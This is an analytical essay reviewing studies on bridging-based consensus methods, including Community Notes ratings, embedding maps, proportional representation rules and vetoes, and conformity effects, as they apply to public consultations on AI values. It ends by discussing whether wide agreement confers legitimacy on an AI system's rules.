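Ratings of notes show that a crowd judging short texts can disagree in more than one way, and that a platform with one axis can run for years without detecting it. But they can't show how many axes a consultation on values would need, or what those axes would be, because a rater may find a note helpful for linking to a good source, whatever the rater values. Even the notes on AI, which X published at the high rate of 22%, provide little evidence about those axes. The keywords used to identify these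 notes included "deepfake", and two people can agree that a video is fake while disagreeing about what a chatbot should say.

The raters also have different incentives from participants in a consultation. They volunteer, and the most active tenth of them cast 62% of the ratings in the June data. Before they can write notes, they must give several ratings that match the system's eventual verdict, which rewards them for anticipating a consensus. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) found that the estimated positions of 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors became less polarised after the platform replaced majority voting with its bridging algorithm. The pattern of disagreement in the ratings may therefore depend partly on what the platform rewards.

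The test would be easy to repeat on votes from a consultation. Anthropic's consultation, for example, collected 38,252 votes from about 1,000 people, and 275 statements remained after moderation. That is about 30 votes for each person or statement a model would have to place, compared with about 63 in the June data from Community Notes. Detecting a second axis would be harder, but it might still be possible.

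An analyst could set aside a few votes from each participant, predict them with zero to three axes, and repeat this with scrambled votes. The analyst should also report the errors separately for votes against popular statements, since a small, consistent minority hardly affects the average error. If a second axis improved predictions more for the real votes than for the scrambled ones, the analyst could then estimate people's positions from their votes on, say, privacy and politics, and use them to predict votes on medical advice. Organisers could also ask participants directly how far they trust doctors, courts and the company building the model, which is impossible with the public data from Community Notes.

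## Do maps with more dimensions, or maps built from text, recover what is lost?

If a test found a second axis in a consultation's votes, the developer would still have to write a selection rule that uses it, and could do so in several ways.

### Rules with several axes

Suppose a developer fits five axes, divides people in two on each, and wants approval from both sides of every axis. A lenient rule checks one axis at a time, so it measures approval in ten overlapping halves of the participants. A strict rule measures approval in all 32 (2^5) combinations of sides, such as people on the left who trust institutions, trust technology companies, and so on.

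The lenient rule can accept a statement that an entire group rejects. In the earlier consultation, 400 people on each side of politics trust institutions and 100 on each side don't. If everyone accepts a statement except the 100 distrusters on the left, approval is 80% on the left, 100% on the right, 100% among trusters and 50% among distrusters. A rule that requires at least 50% approval on each side of each axis would accept the statement.

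The strict rule would catch this, but it needs many more votes. If 100 raters are evenly spread across 32 combinations, each combination has about three. Suppose 80% of the people in every combination really approve of a statement. The chance that at least two out of three raters in one combination approve is about 90%, but the chance that this happens in all 32 is only about 3%. The strict rule would reject almost every statement of this kind, even though it was designed to find them. The lenient rule has about 50 raters in each half and would hardly ever reject such a statement. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating approval in one combination to within 20 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 47 votes, or about 1,500 votes per statement for all 32 combinations.

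Real groups are also uneven in size. If each of five unrelated axes divides people 80 to 20, one person in 3,125 has the rarest combination of positions, so a consultation with 1,000 participants would probably include nobody with that combination.

A looser rule accepts a statement if both sides of any one axis approve. This rule needs few votes, but it gives less protection with each added axis. When an axis is unrelated to a statement, both sides approve at about the overall rate. Once the map includes such an axis, the bridging rule becomes an ordinary approval threshold, and the statement passes if enough people approve overall.

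### Why the axes need a justification

Turning a two-axis map leaves the predicted votes unchanged because each prediction multiplies a person's position by a statement's on each axis and adds the results. A person at (1, 0) and a statement at (0.6, 0.8) give 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If we turn the whole map by 45 degrees, the person moves to (0.71, 0.71) and the statement to (−0.14, 0.99), and the sum is still 0.6. (The penalty on large values prevents the software from stretching the map, but not from turning it.)

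These invented approval rates for one statement in four groups of equal size show how a turn can still change which statements pass.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust institutions | 90% | 60% |
| Distrust institutions | 60% | 30% |

On both the left-right axis and the trust axis, approval is 75% on one side and 45% on the other. A rule that requires 50% approval on both sides of at least one axis therefore rejects the statement. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one of them runs from left-wing distrusters to right-wing trusters. Both groups approve at 60%, so the same rule now accepts the statement, although no one's vote has changed.

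Andreou and Sirivianos chose the orientation in which the first axis captures as much of the variation in the notes' positions as possible. This direction typically moved by only 0.14 degrees when they redrew their sample of notes 400 times. Though stable, it may not be the right direction for a rule, because it depends on which topics people happen to write notes about. A platform with more notes on vaccines could get a different first axis from the same raters.

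A developer who wants approval from both sides of particular axes should therefore explain why those divisions matter. It could define the axes with survey questions on politics and trust instead of using the ones the software finds. It could also choose a method that doesn't depend on axes. Polis groups participants by their distances on the map, which don't change when the map is rotated, and the pairwise score from *The Structure of Bridging* doesn't use a map.

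### New sides for each issue

A developer can also keep two sides but redefine them for each issue, as the PARETO study did. Twenty issues then require 20 divisions, whereas combining 20 two-sided axes would produce more than a million groups. If 100 raters split evenly on an issue, each side still has 50.

Community Notes data suggest that this could help a lot on some topics and very little on others. Within each of ten topics, Andreou and Sirivianos found the direction in which notes varied most and measured its angle to the first axis of the whole map. The angle was about 2 degrees for immigration, elections and guns, so a fixed left-right division would work well for those topics. It was 43 degrees for Ukraine and Russia and 49 degrees for Israel and Gaza. At 49 degrees, a note's place along its topic's main divide depends slightly more on the second axis than on the first, and a fixed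 division would put many raters on the wrong side.

This remedy is harder to apply when the statements express values. If the sides are the people who agree with a statement and the people who disagree with it, that statement can't bridge them. PARETO avoided this because participants took sides on a policy and then rated an answer about it. In a consultation, organisers would need to ask a separate question about the underlying dispute. For example, they could ask whether people trust health agencies, and then look for a rule on medical advice that both sides accept.

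Some issues also have more than two sides. Suppose 1,000 people consider whether an assistant should tell parents what their teenage children ask it. Someone proposes that parents choose either full reports or no reports when they set up the account.

| Position | People | Approve of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Always tell parents | 300 | 90% |
| Tell them only in an emergency | 200 | 20% |
| Never tell them | 500 | 70% |

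If organisers divide people by whether the assistant should ever tell parents, 62% of one side and 70% of the other approve of the proposal. If they divide people by whether it should ever keep a question private, the figures are 56% and 90%. Either way, most people on both sides approve, yet 80% of the middle group reject the proposal, perhaps because it leaves out the option they wanted.

Organisers can fix this by offering all three positions as answers, which creates three groups instead of the eight that three axes would produce. But they have to know about the middle position before they write the question.

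### When text sounds alike but disagrees

The remedies described so far all require people to vote or state their position. A text embedding places people and statements on a map using only what people write. An encoder, a model trained on large amounts of text, turns each passage into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them. This gives a position to a participant who has written one opinion but never voted, and to a new statement that nobody has voted on.

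Hundreds of dimensions may sometimes be necessary. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* shows that, in some cases, a map can closely approximate arbitrary rankings only if its number of dimensions is a substantial fraction of the number of people or options on it. Real opinions are usually more orderly than arbitrary rankings. The more practical problem is that most of an encoder's dimensions may have nothing to do with agreement, because developers mainly train encoders for tasks such as search, where passages on the same topic should be close together.

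Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* on 11 datasets with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Five datasets came from Polis and three from Remesh. The other three were surveys, two on abortion and one on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, in which people wrote their opinions and rated statements written by an AI.

Each test case is a triplet of something a participant wrote, a statement that person rated higher and one they rated lower. The encoder is correct if it places the higher-rated statement closer to the person's own text, so guessing would score 50%. Closeness means cosine similarity, which is 1 when the encoder's lists of numbers for two texts point in the same direction.

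On these natural triplets, the best encoder scored 65.2%. People were also 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve of the 20% of statements closest to their own text than of the 20% furthest from it. But this could be because people who agree also tend to use the same words. To separate opinion from wording, the team had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts to make 875 hard triplets, in which one version kept the opinion but changed the wording and the other kept most of the wording but reversed the opinion.

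In one example, the original text begins "It should be legal" and adds that religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The version that agrees with the original talks about keeping legislation secular and shares few words with the original. The best encoder scored the reversed version as more similar to the original (0.87) than the agreeing version (0.82).

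| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets | Natural, after retraining | Hard, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

BGE-large rated the text with the opposite opinion as the closer match in about 94% of the hard triplets. Blair and colleagues conclude that the encoders succeed on natural triplets almost entirely because of wording and other features that happen to go with agreement. The hard triplets support a slightly weaker claim, that wording usually outweighs opinion when the two conflict. Wording and opinion also conflict much more sharply in these triplets than in most real conversations. Still, short statements about AI are vulnerable to this error, since "The assistant should give its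 opinion" and "The assistant should not give its opinion" differ by one word.

A developer who grouped participants with such an encoder could put opponents in the same group because they write alike. If the groups differed mainly in style, a statement that both groups approved would be popular but might not bridge any disagreement.

### Retraining the encoder

Blair and colleagues describe an encoder's preference between two statements as the sum of two parts:

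margin = agreement part + λ × wording part

Ordinary cosine similarity sets λ, the weight on the wording part, to 1. Suppose the agreement part favours the right statement by 0.10 and the wording part favours the wrong one by 0.15. The margin is then −0.05, and the encoder chooses the wrong statement. If λ is 0.5, the margin is +0.025, and it chooses the right one. The team proves that if the wording part favours the wrong statement on average at every level of agreement between the texts, any λ that is at least 0 and less than 1 gives a lower expected training loss than λ = 1.

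To reduce λ in practice, they retrained each encoder on artificial hard triplets about other political and social issues. They stopped early because too much training would have taught the encoders to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Retraining on 750 triplets raised the best encoder's accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%. With ordinary training triplets, in which the agreeing text also shared the original's wording, accuracy reached only 59.3%.

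The improvement on natural triplets was much smaller. Averaged over participants, accuracy rose by two percentage points. Predictions improved for 52% of people and worsened for 31%. In the survey on chatbots, the closest of the 11 to a consultation on AI values, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points when each participant counted equally, and fell from 69.7% to 65.9% when each triplet counted equally.

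### A map fitted to each topic's votes

A simpler method worked better. Blair and colleagues left the best encoder unchanged and used votes on each topic to learn a projection, which combines the encoder's many numbers into a shorter list. It predicts how much a person will like a statement as

predicted preference = −(distance between their text and the statement after projection)²

With 20 numbers per text, this method reached 77.6% accuracy on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, although it had not been trained on any hard triplets. In the example about religion and politics, the agreeing text now had a similarity of 0.99 and the reversed one −0.74. About 50 triplets per topic were enough to beat the retrained encoder on natural data, and accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000. The encoder's numbers therefore already contained information about people's opinions, and the votes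 made it possible to locate it.

The team tried projections with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. Accuracy rose until 20 dimensions and then levelled off, but ten already gave 77.1% on natural triplets and 80.4% on hard ones. So reducing each text to a single number loses some information even when the axis is fitted to the topic, but most of the encoder's dimensions are unnecessary. Together with the angles from Community Notes, this suggests that a modest number of dimensions chosen for each topic may be enough, even though one fixed axis for all topics is not.

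People don't necessarily disagree in ten or 20 ways about each topic. Unlike Community Notes, this model has no intercept, so it may use some dimensions to represent a statement's overall popularity. Others may help it match statements that express the same opinion in different words.

The comparison also doesn't show how much fitting each topic separately helps. The retrained encoder learned from artificial text, while the projections learned from real votes, so the use of real votes could account for much of the improvement. A single projection trained on the votes from all 11 datasets would help separate the two explanations. The team tested the projections on new participants but not necessarily on new statements, and the three surveys had only five to ten statements each. A projection could do well on those surveys partly by learning which statements most people liked. The result on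 hard triplets eases this concern somewhat, because those texts were new.

The average across datasets is less reliable than the total of 1.46 million triplets suggests, because it weights every dataset equally. About 93% of the triplets came from one Polis conversation in Bowling Green, and the other four Polis datasets had 11 to 19 participants each.

### From a better map to a bridging consensus

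To find a consensus, a bridging rule also needs data on whether people approve of each statement. Ranking two statements correctly doesn't provide this, because a person may prefer one to the other and reject both. Blair and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing similarity with people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.42 with the original encoder to 0.72 with the projection in one of the abortion surveys, but only from 0.25 to 0.33 in the chatbot survey.

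They also used the maps to group Remesh participants and checked whether people approved of comments from their own group more often than those from other groups. The difference averaged 5.6 percentage points with the original encoder, 6.7 with the retrained one and 6.6 with the projection. These groups are only slightly opposed, so approval from all of them would be weak evidence of bridging. The projection's advantage over the original encoder could easily be due to chance.

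Finally, a map built from text leaves out people who vote but never write. The Polis data in the study include only participants who wrote at least one statement, and even they often wrote too little. When GPT-4o sorted a sample of the retrained encoder's errors by cause, it attributed 73% of those from Bowling Green to too little text. Asking people to write more would improve the map, but it would cover fewer people because some would leave instead.

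## Whom does the resulting consensus represent?

Most of the public never takes part in a consultation, and a few of those who do may cast most of the votes. A map built from text also leaves out participants who never write. Finally, the few statements a developer chooses may include none that a particular group of voters supports.

### Between the public and the participants

Organisers can narrow this gap with quotas, recruiting until the participants match the population on characteristics such as age, gender, income and region, as Anthropic's survey company did. If the sample is still unbalanced, they can reweight it by counting each person's votes according to

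weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the participants

Suppose 60% of adults, but only 300 of 1,000 participants, have no university degree. Each non-graduate gets a weight of 2, and each graduate gets 0.57. If 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates approve of a statement, its approval is 71% before reweighting and 62% afterwards. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. Here, it is about as precise as an estimate from 700 equally weighted participants.

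Both methods assume that the non-graduates who took part think like those who didn't. Suppose half of all adults, at every level of education, are enthusiastic about AI and half are wary of it. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of wary people approve of a statement, true approval is 60%. But if three quarters of the participants at each level of education are enthusiasts, measured approval is 70%, and weighting by education won't change it. The organisers could weight by attitude to AI instead, but only if they have the public's answers to the same question from a survey with a better sample.

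Quotas also work differently here than in an ordinary poll. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval in any named group, so doubling a group's share of the sample makes that group's figure more precise but doesn't otherwise affect the score. The score depends instead on who takes part within each group. In Polis, the make-up of the sample affects which groups exist, since 200 people with an unusual outlook are more likely to form their own cluster than 20 are.

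Community Notes relies on volunteers, and some language communities supply very few. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When they reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall distribution of ratings per note, the publication rate rose to 11.7%, so the shortfall seems to come from a lack of ratings rather than from how the algorithm treats Greek notes. They recommend recruiting more raters in languages like Greek. Lowering the threshold for publication would be riskier, because a coordinated group could take over a small community of raters most easily.

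### Between the participants and the most active voters

On Community Notes, the most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings, or about 4,600 each, while the least active 90% cast about 85 each. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0.718 for these ratings. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same number of ratings and close to 1 if one person gave almost all of them. These figures leave out most people with fewer than ten ratings, so the concentration among all raters is probably higher.

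People who rate many notes still get only one rating per note. They have more influence partly because they rate so many notes, and partly because the penalty on large values pulls people with few ratings towards the middle of the map. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that a small core of raters may therefore shape the axes for everyone. This concentration biases the result only if the core's opinions differ from other people's, which Andreou and Sirivianos did not test.

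The same thing can happen in a consultation. Suppose 100 keen participants vote on all 200 statements and the other 900 vote on ten each. The average statement gets 100 votes from the keen participants and 45 from everyone else, so a tenth of the participants cast 69% of the votes. If 80% of the keen participants and 40% of the others approve of a statement, its measured approval is 68%, although only 44% of all participants would approve of it.

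Reweighting by activity would correct this on average, but the estimate for 900 people would be based on 45 votes. Asking everyone for the same number of votes, or at least having everyone vote on the finalists, is better.

That doesn't help with the statements, which come from whoever chooses to write. On Community Notes, 71% of notes by authors who also rate fell on the author's own side of the main axis, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If one side writes more, more of the statements will favor that side, whatever the voters think.

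### Justified representation for a fifth of the voters

Suppose 100 people vote and the developer will choose five statements. Eighty people approve only of statements A to E. The other 20, like the people who distrusted institutions in the earlier example, approve only of statement F. If the developer picks the five most popular statements, the result will be A to E, and the 20 will have approved of none of them.

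Justified representation, the standard that Halpern and colleagues used for shortlists, rules this out. With n voters and k statements to choose, any group of at least n/k voters who all approve of the same statement must include someone who approves of a chosen statement. Here n/k is 20, so the group is just large enough, and F has to replace one of the other five.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because one group member's approval of a chosen statement is enough to satisfy it. If one of the 20 also approves of A, the developer can go back to choosing A to E, since the other 19 are too few to make a claim of their own. The developer can do the same if all 20 approve of A because it only asks the assistant to be polite.

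*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish and colleagues, introduced a balanced version of justified representation. Each of the n voters must be assigned to one of the k chosen statements, with about n/k voters per statement. The assignment must not leave a group of at least n/k voters who all approve of the same statement but none of whom approves of the one they were assigned. With five statements, one popular statement can then account for only about a fifth of the voters.

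Suppose everyone approves of statement A, 60 people also approve of B to E, and the other 40 also approve of F. Choosing A to E satisfies the ordinary version, because everyone approves of A. It fails the balanced version, because only 20 people can be assigned to A, so at least 20 of the 40 who approve of F would be assigned to a statement they do not approve of.

For a group of exactly one fifth, the balanced version may add nothing. If 20 people approve of A and F and the other 80 approve of A to E, the 20 can fill A's places and the 80 can fill those of B to E, so the developer may still leave out F. Graded ratings, which Fish and colleagues had in mind when they defined their requirement, would help. If the 20 people rate A at 4 out of 6 and F at 6, they all prefer F to anything on the list, so the list no longer meets the requirement.

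### Selection rules compared on Remesh data

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet tested how much these requirements cost in practice. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, they applied six selection rules to the answers that Americans gave on Remesh to six questions about protests. Each question had between 105 and 307 participants and about as many answers. The team scored each shortlist on five measures:

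- the share of participants who approve of nothing on the list;
- the same share within each of five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, reported as the median of the five;
- consensus, which is the lowest approval in any political group for whichever listed statement does best on that score;
- the coverage gap, which is how differently people voted on the most neglected unlisted statement and the listed statement closest to it;
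- redundancy, the share of the list that nearly duplicates something else on it.

A question counted as controversial if more than 20% of participants approved of none of five randomly chosen statements. The table gives the results for those questions.

| Rule | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Most approvals | Leaves out about as many people as random choice, or more, and usually has the largest coverage gap |
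| Bridging | Highest minimum approval across political groups | Best consensus, and better representation than engagement |
| Diversity | Smallest coverage gap | Best coverage and least redundancy, with no guarantee of representation |
| Justified representation | Most approvals among people who still have nothing | Large early gains in representation, with consensus similar to engagement |
| Balanced version | The same, with a limit on how many people each statement can account for | Similar to ordinary justified representation |
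| Balanced version with diversity | The same, while avoiding near-duplicates | Usually the best representation for lists of two or three, with low redundancy |

Choosing the most popular statements can be less representative than choosing at random because the same people often approve of all of them. The rules based on justified representation avoid this by setting aside everyone who is already represented by a chosen statement. Their advantage is largest for short lists. With more places to fill, the diversity rule sometimes left out fewer people than either the ordinary or the balanced version of these rules.

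Hafid and colleagues conclude that no rule is best on every measure, and that the last rule in the table offers the best compromise for short lists. The evidence is thin, since only two of the six questions were controversial, and one of those had 105 participants. Two of the measures are also lenient. The median across five political groups stays the same however badly the two worst-served groups do, so a list could fail both completely and still score well. The redundancy results are also hard to interpret, because the team set the threshold for near-duplicates at 0.8. By the team's own definition, two statements would count as near-duplicates even if 80% of participants voted differently on them.

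Another weakness of the consensus measure is that it depends only on the best statement in the list. A developer could choose one bridging statement, fill the other four places with statements favoured by people it leaves out, and get the same score as for five bridging statements. That list would summarise public opinion well, but it would be a poor set of rules for a model, because the measure doesn't require the four added statements to be acceptable to other groups.

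### Generative social choice

These rules can choose only among statements that participants wrote. *Generative Social Choice* extends the balanced requirement to any statement that a language model could write. In each round, the model writes the statement that would best satisfy a group of the required size among participants who don't yet have a statement. The procedure estimates how much each of them would like it and assigns it to its strongest supporters. With five statements, each is assigned to a fifth of the participants. A cohesive fifth is therefore entitled to a statement even if none of its members wrote one they all like.

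The guarantee holds only if the model finds the best statement and predicts people's reactions correctly. A useful check is to show the statements to people whose opinions the model never read. Fish and colleagues did this in a survey on abortion by having a separate group of participants rate the statements, as Blair and colleagues describe.

Each statement on such a list may still appeal to only one group, so a developer who wants a single rule that everyone can accept needs a different guarantee.

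### A veto for every group, in proportion to its size

Remesh in effect gives a veto to each group that the organisers thought to name. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, instead give every possible group of voters a limited veto. They start from a source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and define a group's power by how much of that source it can reject. A group T blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and

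share of the source in that set > 1 − (size of T / number of voters) + ε

The proportional veto core contains every statement that no group of voters blocks. Blocking is harder when ε, a small tolerance, is higher. Apart from this tolerance, a fifth of the voters can block a statement if they agree that more than 80% of what the model writes is better. For half the voters, that threshold falls to 50%. A single voter out of 100 can block only the 1% they like least.

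A simple procedure shows that some statements can survive all these vetoes. Let 100 voters take turns striking out slightly less than 1% of the statements each, removing the ones they like least among those that remain. A few statements are left at the end. Now suppose 20 voters all prefer the same 82% of statements to statement X. Only 18% of statements, including X, lie outside that set, and the 20 voters can strike out almost 20% between them. They will therefore remove X before anything in the 82%, so no statement that they could block survives.

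Nobody can rank everything that a language model might write, so Chooi and colleagues work with a sample of voters and statements. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, finding a statement in the core takes about 1/ε² of each, whatever the size of the population, and they prove that no method can always do better. In their experiments, the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to count votes, sometimes picked statements well outside the core. Statements that a language model generated to find common ground usually did well, though less so when the model was poorly matched to the population. However, ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the simulated voters' preferences, so the tests may exaggerate how well a model can predict what people will accept.

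How well a minority is protected depends heavily on the source of the statements. If 30% of the statements a model writes are hostile to a group that makes up 20% of voters, the group can block only the worst 20% of all statements, and the mildest third of the hostile ones could still win. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters need to find the source broadly acceptable. One of their suggestions is to have the model answer from the perspective of a randomly drawn voter. This ties the mix of statements to the make-up of the population, but the group still depends on the model to portray it fairly.

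### Consensus as a region, and the people outside it

A developer may want to know the whole range of positions that people accept, and not just one statement. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, model this as a region in a space of opinions. They assume that an embedding places each statement on a single axis, for example from letting AI development proceed freely to banning it beyond a certain level of capability. Each person accepts one continuous stretch of the axis. The score of an interval I is

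score(I) = average over all statements of (approvals − non-approvals), counting statements outside I as zero

The consensus region is the interval with the highest score. To estimate it, the software samples statements, orders them along the axis and looks for the consecutive run with the largest total. Here is an invented example with 100 voters.

| Position on the axis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
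|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 20 | 55 | 65 | 45 | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| Approvals minus non-approvals | −60 | +10 | +30 | −10 | +20 | +10 | −60 |

The best run, from statement 2 to statement 6, has a total of 60. It includes statement 4, which most people don't approve of, because leaving it out would lose the statements on one side of it. If the 20 people who approve of statement 7 approve of nothing else, they accept none of the statements in the run. The formula sets no minimum for any person or group, so a statement that 51% approve of adds to the score even if the other 49% strongly object.

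People who write more also have more influence. Blair and colleagues weight each part of the axis by how many statements fall there, on the grounds that people write more about what matters to them. But suppose someone submits three more versions of statement 4, and they get the same approval. The total for the long run falls to 30, below the 40 for statements 2 and 3 alone, so statements 5 and 6 drop out of the consensus region even though no one has changed their mind about them.

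The method needs few votes from each person if its assumptions hold. Someone who accepts a single stretch of the axis only has to reveal where it begins and ends, and each answer can roughly halve the range left to search. In simulations with 100 voters and 100,000 statements, finding both ends took slightly more than 30 votes per person. Asking only some of the voters about each statement worked much worse. None of the simulated voters gave inconsistent answers or accepted two separate parts of the axis.

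Blair and colleagues recognise that their formula doesn't penalise a region for missing what a voter accepts, and suggest that other definitions of consensus might. One option is to require the region to overlap with the accepted range of at least some members of every group of a given size. In the example, a region that included statement 7 would have to include a position that 80% of voters don't approve of, so it might be more honest to report two regions.

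### Votes cast to influence the result

The methods described so far assume that people vote for what they believe. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines how a coordinated group could make Community Notes register agreement that doesn't exist. Because the system infers people's viewpoints from their ratings, members of one group can appear to come from opposing sides. Using the platform's historical data, the study found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. In unusual cases, even a "not helpful" rating could raise a note's score.

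The 10.7% applies to the core matrix factorisation, without the other defences that X uses against abuse. The researchers have since added protections to the live system, so the figure doesn't measure how many notes someone could manipulate today. But it shows that approval from apparently opposed people is weaker evidence when the same votes determine who counts as opposed. Polis has this problem too. Organisers can reduce the risk by recruiting participants themselves and by having everyone vote on the finalists, since ten votes out of 1,000 make little difference.

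People may also change their votes to fit in. Since September 2022, Community Notes contributors have had to rate notes in line with the system's verdicts before they can write their own. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) compares ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

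We would expect this pattern if people were guessing the verdict, but other explanations are possible. Twitter made notes visible to all its American users in October 2022 and changed owners later that month, so the posts, the notes and the raters may all have changed. There is no control group for the rule, and Alimohammadi and colleagues say some of their comparisons cannot identify the cause.

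Their model explains why conformity would be a problem even if each person adjusted only a little:

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

Suppose someone thinks a note deserves 0, expects the system to settle on 1, and has a ρ of 0.7. They report 0.3. If many people do this, the software measures a mixture of what they think and what they expect others to think. People who mildly dissent may appear to side with the majority. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri's finding that positions became less polarised under the bridging algorithm could therefore reflect real agreement or better guesses about what others think.

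Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead. The software fits the usual model and measures how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. It then refits the model, weighting each person by 1 divided by their average squared error. Someone whose ratings are typically off by 0.2 counts four times as much as someone whose ratings are off by 0.4. A person who always disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as the model can predict the disagreement from their viewpoint. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%, so large errors remained common.

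The proposal removes the direct reward for agreeing with the majority. But like the scheme that Goyal, Arora and Goel criticised, it would give less weight to people whose objections don't fit the single axis. Alimohammadi and colleagues' proof that their weights are the best choice also assumes that people report their real opinions, and they leave open whether the weights would encourage honest reporting.

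The organisers of a consultation on AI values can avoid most of this pressure without weighting anyone's votes. They can pay every participant the same amount, hide the running totals until people have voted, and let people submit statements whether or not they agreed with the outcome.

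## Does wide agreement give a statement authority over an AI system's values?

Suppose that in an ideal consultation, the participants resemble the public, everyone votes honestly on every finalist statement, and 85% of each opinion group approves of a rule for an AI assistant. The developer now knows what people approve of, but still needs a reason to apply the rule to those who voted against it or never voted.

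Wide approval of a rule might be evidence that the rule is morally correct. It might make the rule legitimate, meaning that the developer is entitled to apply it even to people who disagree. Or it might only show that people will trust an assistant that follows the rule. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a company could find a morally correct rule by itself and have no right to impose it, and an assistant could win people's trust by flattering them.

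### The argument from reasonable disagreement

The case for giving a bridging consensus authority goes roughly like this:

1. People disagree about values, and often reasonably.
2. An AI system that serves many people should follow rules that are acceptable to those it affects.
3. A bridging consensus shows which rules are acceptable to them.
4. So the system should follow statements that have a bridging consensus behind them.

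*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) takes from Rawls the idea that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value that evidence and reason alone won't reconcile. But the word "reasonable" excludes some opinions that a vote matrix still counts.

Acceptability is a more plausible requirement for some systems than for others. A chatbot that recommends wine doesn't need national consent. Gabriel suggests that legitimacy may matter little for weak systems, while those that make decisions on a national or international scale may need the public's endorsement. People can also switch assistants more easily than they can leave a country, but rental applicants can't switch the assistant a landlord uses to screen them.

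The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a bridging consensus reveals what is acceptable. People may vote against a rule they would consider fair because they prefer another one, or approve of a rule without realising what it would do. A platform could measure acceptability better by including the question "Could you live with this rule if most other people wanted it?", but the answers would still depend on how well people understood the consequences.

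Even if every premise holds, other procedures might be just as legitimate. Gabriel discusses principles that people already endorse for different reasons, principles they would choose without knowing their own beliefs or position in society, and principles they adopt through voting and discussion. Bridging combines elements of the first and last. The argument therefore supports a presumption in favour of a bridging consensus. A developer that departs from one may have good reasons, but it should explain them publicly.

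### Approval and moral truth

One objection is that agreement is a fact about people's opinions and can't make a value right. If both parties share a prejudice, counting their votes more carefully won't correct it.

The best reply is that a bridging consensus is meant to establish legitimacy, not moral truth. Gabriel argues that no existing moral theory seems to capture the whole truth about morality, and that even if someone found one that did, they could not convince everyone else of it. Building it into AI would then impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He concludes that developers should look for principles that are fair to people who disagree, instead of trying to identify the true morality and program it in.

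This answers the objection, but it means a developer can no longer defend a rule as right on the grounds that it won the vote. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a record of preferences alone would show the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of ranking, and that one has to know the reasons for it to recognise it as progress.

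Consulting many people can still help a developer find better values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats this benefit as separate from legitimacy. Nobody knows the whole truth, so an inclusive discussion may raise considerations that the developer's staff missed. But the rules then improve because of the new consideration, which may come from a single participant whose statement gets few votes.

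### Rights that hold without a consensus

Suppose 85% of each opinion group agrees that the assistant should refuse to help followers of a small, unpopular religion find a place of worship. Few people would accept that this agreement settles what the assistant should do. The argument from reasonable disagreement was meant to prevent some people from imposing their values on others, but here it would justify doing so.

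Human rights are the obvious candidate for a limit. Gabriel considers them a promising basis for a global overlapping consensus because different traditions support them for different reasons. Some people believe life is sacred, and others see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. But rights not to be harmed, which have wide support, leave many of an assistant's decisions open. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

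If rights bind an AI system only because most people endorse them, they stop protecting a minority as soon as support for that minority's rights collapses. Some rights have a better foundation than majority support. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, the legitimacy of principles for AI depends on first recognising people's right to speak about and influence them. Participants in a consultation therefore can't legitimately vote to silence some of their number, because the consultation's authority depends on their equal standing. This argument supports free expression and equal treatment fairly well, but it doesn't obviously support privacy, which needs a separate defence.

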